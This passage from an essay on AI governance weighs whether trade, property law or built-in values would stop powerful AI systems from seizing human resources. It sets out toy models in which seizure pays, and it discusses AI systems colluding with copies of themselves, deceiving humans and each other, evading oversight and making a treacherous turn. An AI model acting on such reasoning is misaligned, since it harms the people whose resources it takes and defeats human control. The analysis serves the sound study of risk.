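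Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But these studies involve people with similar abilities, so they provide little evidence about whether trade would restrain a party that could soon make everything for itself.

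### How long an AI system would need human workers

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal works only while humans have something to sell. They think this could last long after AI systems become better than humans at every job, because of what economists call comparative advantage. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. She hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI system might hire humans for simple jobs so that it could use its computing power for more valuable ones.

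Whether an AI system too strong to punish would still hold back depends on which resources it lacks. Suppose it needs a server repaired. A robot could do the job with 5 units of energy but would also use computing power, while a human would need 20 units of energy for food, heating and transport. If the system has plenty of energy but little computing power, it hires the human. If energy is its scarcest resource, hiring the human wastes 15 units. Salib and Goldstein concede that the system would then have a strong incentive to take the world's energy and let humans starve.

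Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If robots became very cheap, an AI system might still gain by hiring humans, but only for less than they needed to live on. Comparative advantage doesn't protect what humans already own either, because a system that seized all the farmland could still hire the people who used to own it. It would prevent the seizure only if those people worked much less productively afterwards.

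### Would AI systems protect property for their own sake?

Some people who debate AI risk online give another reason why humans might keep their property. They expect many AI systems to compete with one another, each with chips, money and factories that the others might steal. All of these systems would want a legal system that prevented theft, and humans would benefit because they already own property under the same laws. An AI-run company that neglected its business to plan a coup would lose customers to its competitors, and AI systems working for the police would try to stop the coup. The AI systems might also hesitate to rob weaker parties in case newer systems later robbed them.

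*Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* disputes nearly every step of this argument. It comes from MIRI, which also drafted the treaty backed by the threat of sabotage. One system might get so far ahead that it had no competitors, or several might build a joint successor to pursue all their goals. MIRI admits it is hard to predict whether a single system will dominate. But even if many systems survived, they could respect one another's property without respecting ours, just as humans don't consider a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs and never recognised property rights for dodos.

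AI systems might also trust one another in ways humans couldn't share. They could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to make their honesty easy to check, or build a third system that both trusted. Humans who tried to join such an arrangement couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

To show why laws favouring the weak might not last, *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* imagines a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the major decisions by running across a board marked with the options. The law requires the human residents to obey. MIRI's authors predict that the humans would soon have nearly all the real power, although they don't claim to be certain.

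The comparison with hens and dodos leaves out that humans own nearly everything now, and that AI systems would acquire their first property under human law. If the AI systems decided to ignore human ownership, they would have to agree on how to divide what they took, and might fight over it.

Suppose the world's resources total 100 units, of which humans own 50 and ten AI systems own 5 each. If the systems took everything from the humans and shared it equally, each would have 10. But if they went to war with each other over it, each could expect to end up with only 2. Seizure would be worthwhile unless they thought the chance of such a war was more than 62.5 per cent. If humans owned only 1 unit, each system would already have 9.9 and would gain only 0.1 by taking the rest, so any chance of war above 1.25 per cent would deter them.

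The property argument may therefore work better for humans who own a little than for humans who own most of the planet. Its proponents could be right that AI systems would leave a small human community alone, even if MIRI is right that they would not leave humans in control of half the world's resources.

One of the less certain premises in MIRI's reply is that AI systems could inspect each other. A system that could deceive humans might also be able to deceive other AI systems, and would have the same reasons to try. If inspection did work, humans might be able to use it too, but they would first have to find an AI system they could trust to help. But some systems may not need inspection to cooperate against humans. Copies of the same model might have the same goals and care little about which copy owned what.

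The city of mice analogy exaggerates the difficulty if AI systems surpass humans by less than humans surpass mice. Unlike mice, humans can understand a law and complain when someone breaks it. A child who inherits a house usually keeps it, even though she is weaker than the adults around her, because many adults care about children and because the same courts protect the adults' own houses. Humans would need some AI systems to have similar reasons to protect them.

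Thompson mentions another possible restraint, proposed by the economist Joshua Gans in 2018. To seize all the world's resources, an AI system might have to delegate some of the work to other AI systems. If it weren't sure it could control them, it might hold back, like a king who doesn't trust his generals with a large army. Thompson sets this aside by assuming his system could control any other system it used.

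Even if property law survived, humans could lose their property legally. AI systems could persuade people to sign contracts they didn't understand, or lobby for laws that favoured AI-run companies. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, Parliament passed thousands of acts enclosing common land, and many villagers who had grazed animals there lost the right to do so.

### Rules, interests and values

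A landlord who would like to evict his tenant and use the flat himself may leave her alone because a court would fine him, because he needs the rent, or because he thinks evicting her would be wrong. He loses the first reason if the court closes and the second if he becomes rich. His belief that eviction is wrong could survive both changes, although he might change his mind.

Rules restrain a party only if breaking them brings a penalty, like the landlord's fine. A governance framework can impose such a penalty directly, but not on a party too strong to punish.

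Restraint by interest depends on what a party would lose even if nobody punished it, such as taxes or useful trade. A framework can't make a party need anything, but it can influence the quantities in Thompson's condition. For example, Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could prepare to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt AI systems more than humans, who mostly use ordinary chips. If it meant that a system could gain 60 from a sudden seizure instead of 100, with *T* still at 40 and *s* at 10, the patience needed for restraint would fall from 0.67 to 0.40.

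A framework could also try to keep *s* low. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They suggest forbidding AI systems to increase their own abilities without human oversight, and perhaps to get better at certain jobs that humans do best. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, they would base the penalty on how much it helped the system escape control. Such rules could preserve the system's interest in cooperation, but the system might break them secretly, just as it might secretly exceed a cap on its growth.

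Restraint by values depends on what the party cares about. Only this kind of restraint could protect Hume's imaginary creatures, who were too weak to make humans treat them fairly. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed designing AI systems with an internal motivation to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein contrast this plan with their own, which relies on lawsuits and other outside incentives. A government could require developers to try to train AI systems to have this motivation, and punish those who didn't, but it couldn't make the training succeed. Nor could it easily confirm that the training had worked, because an AI that behaved well in tests might still make a treacherous turn later.

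Even a weak concern for humans might matter once a system no longer needed them. Suppose taxing and seizing would both yield 40 per period after the first, so self-interest alone would lead the system to seize everything. If the system also valued leaving humans some of their property at 5 per period, taxing would be worth 45 to it, and it would hold back if δ were at least 0.92. That concern would no longer be enough if *s* rose to 45. A system that refused outright to rob people would hold back however large *s* became.
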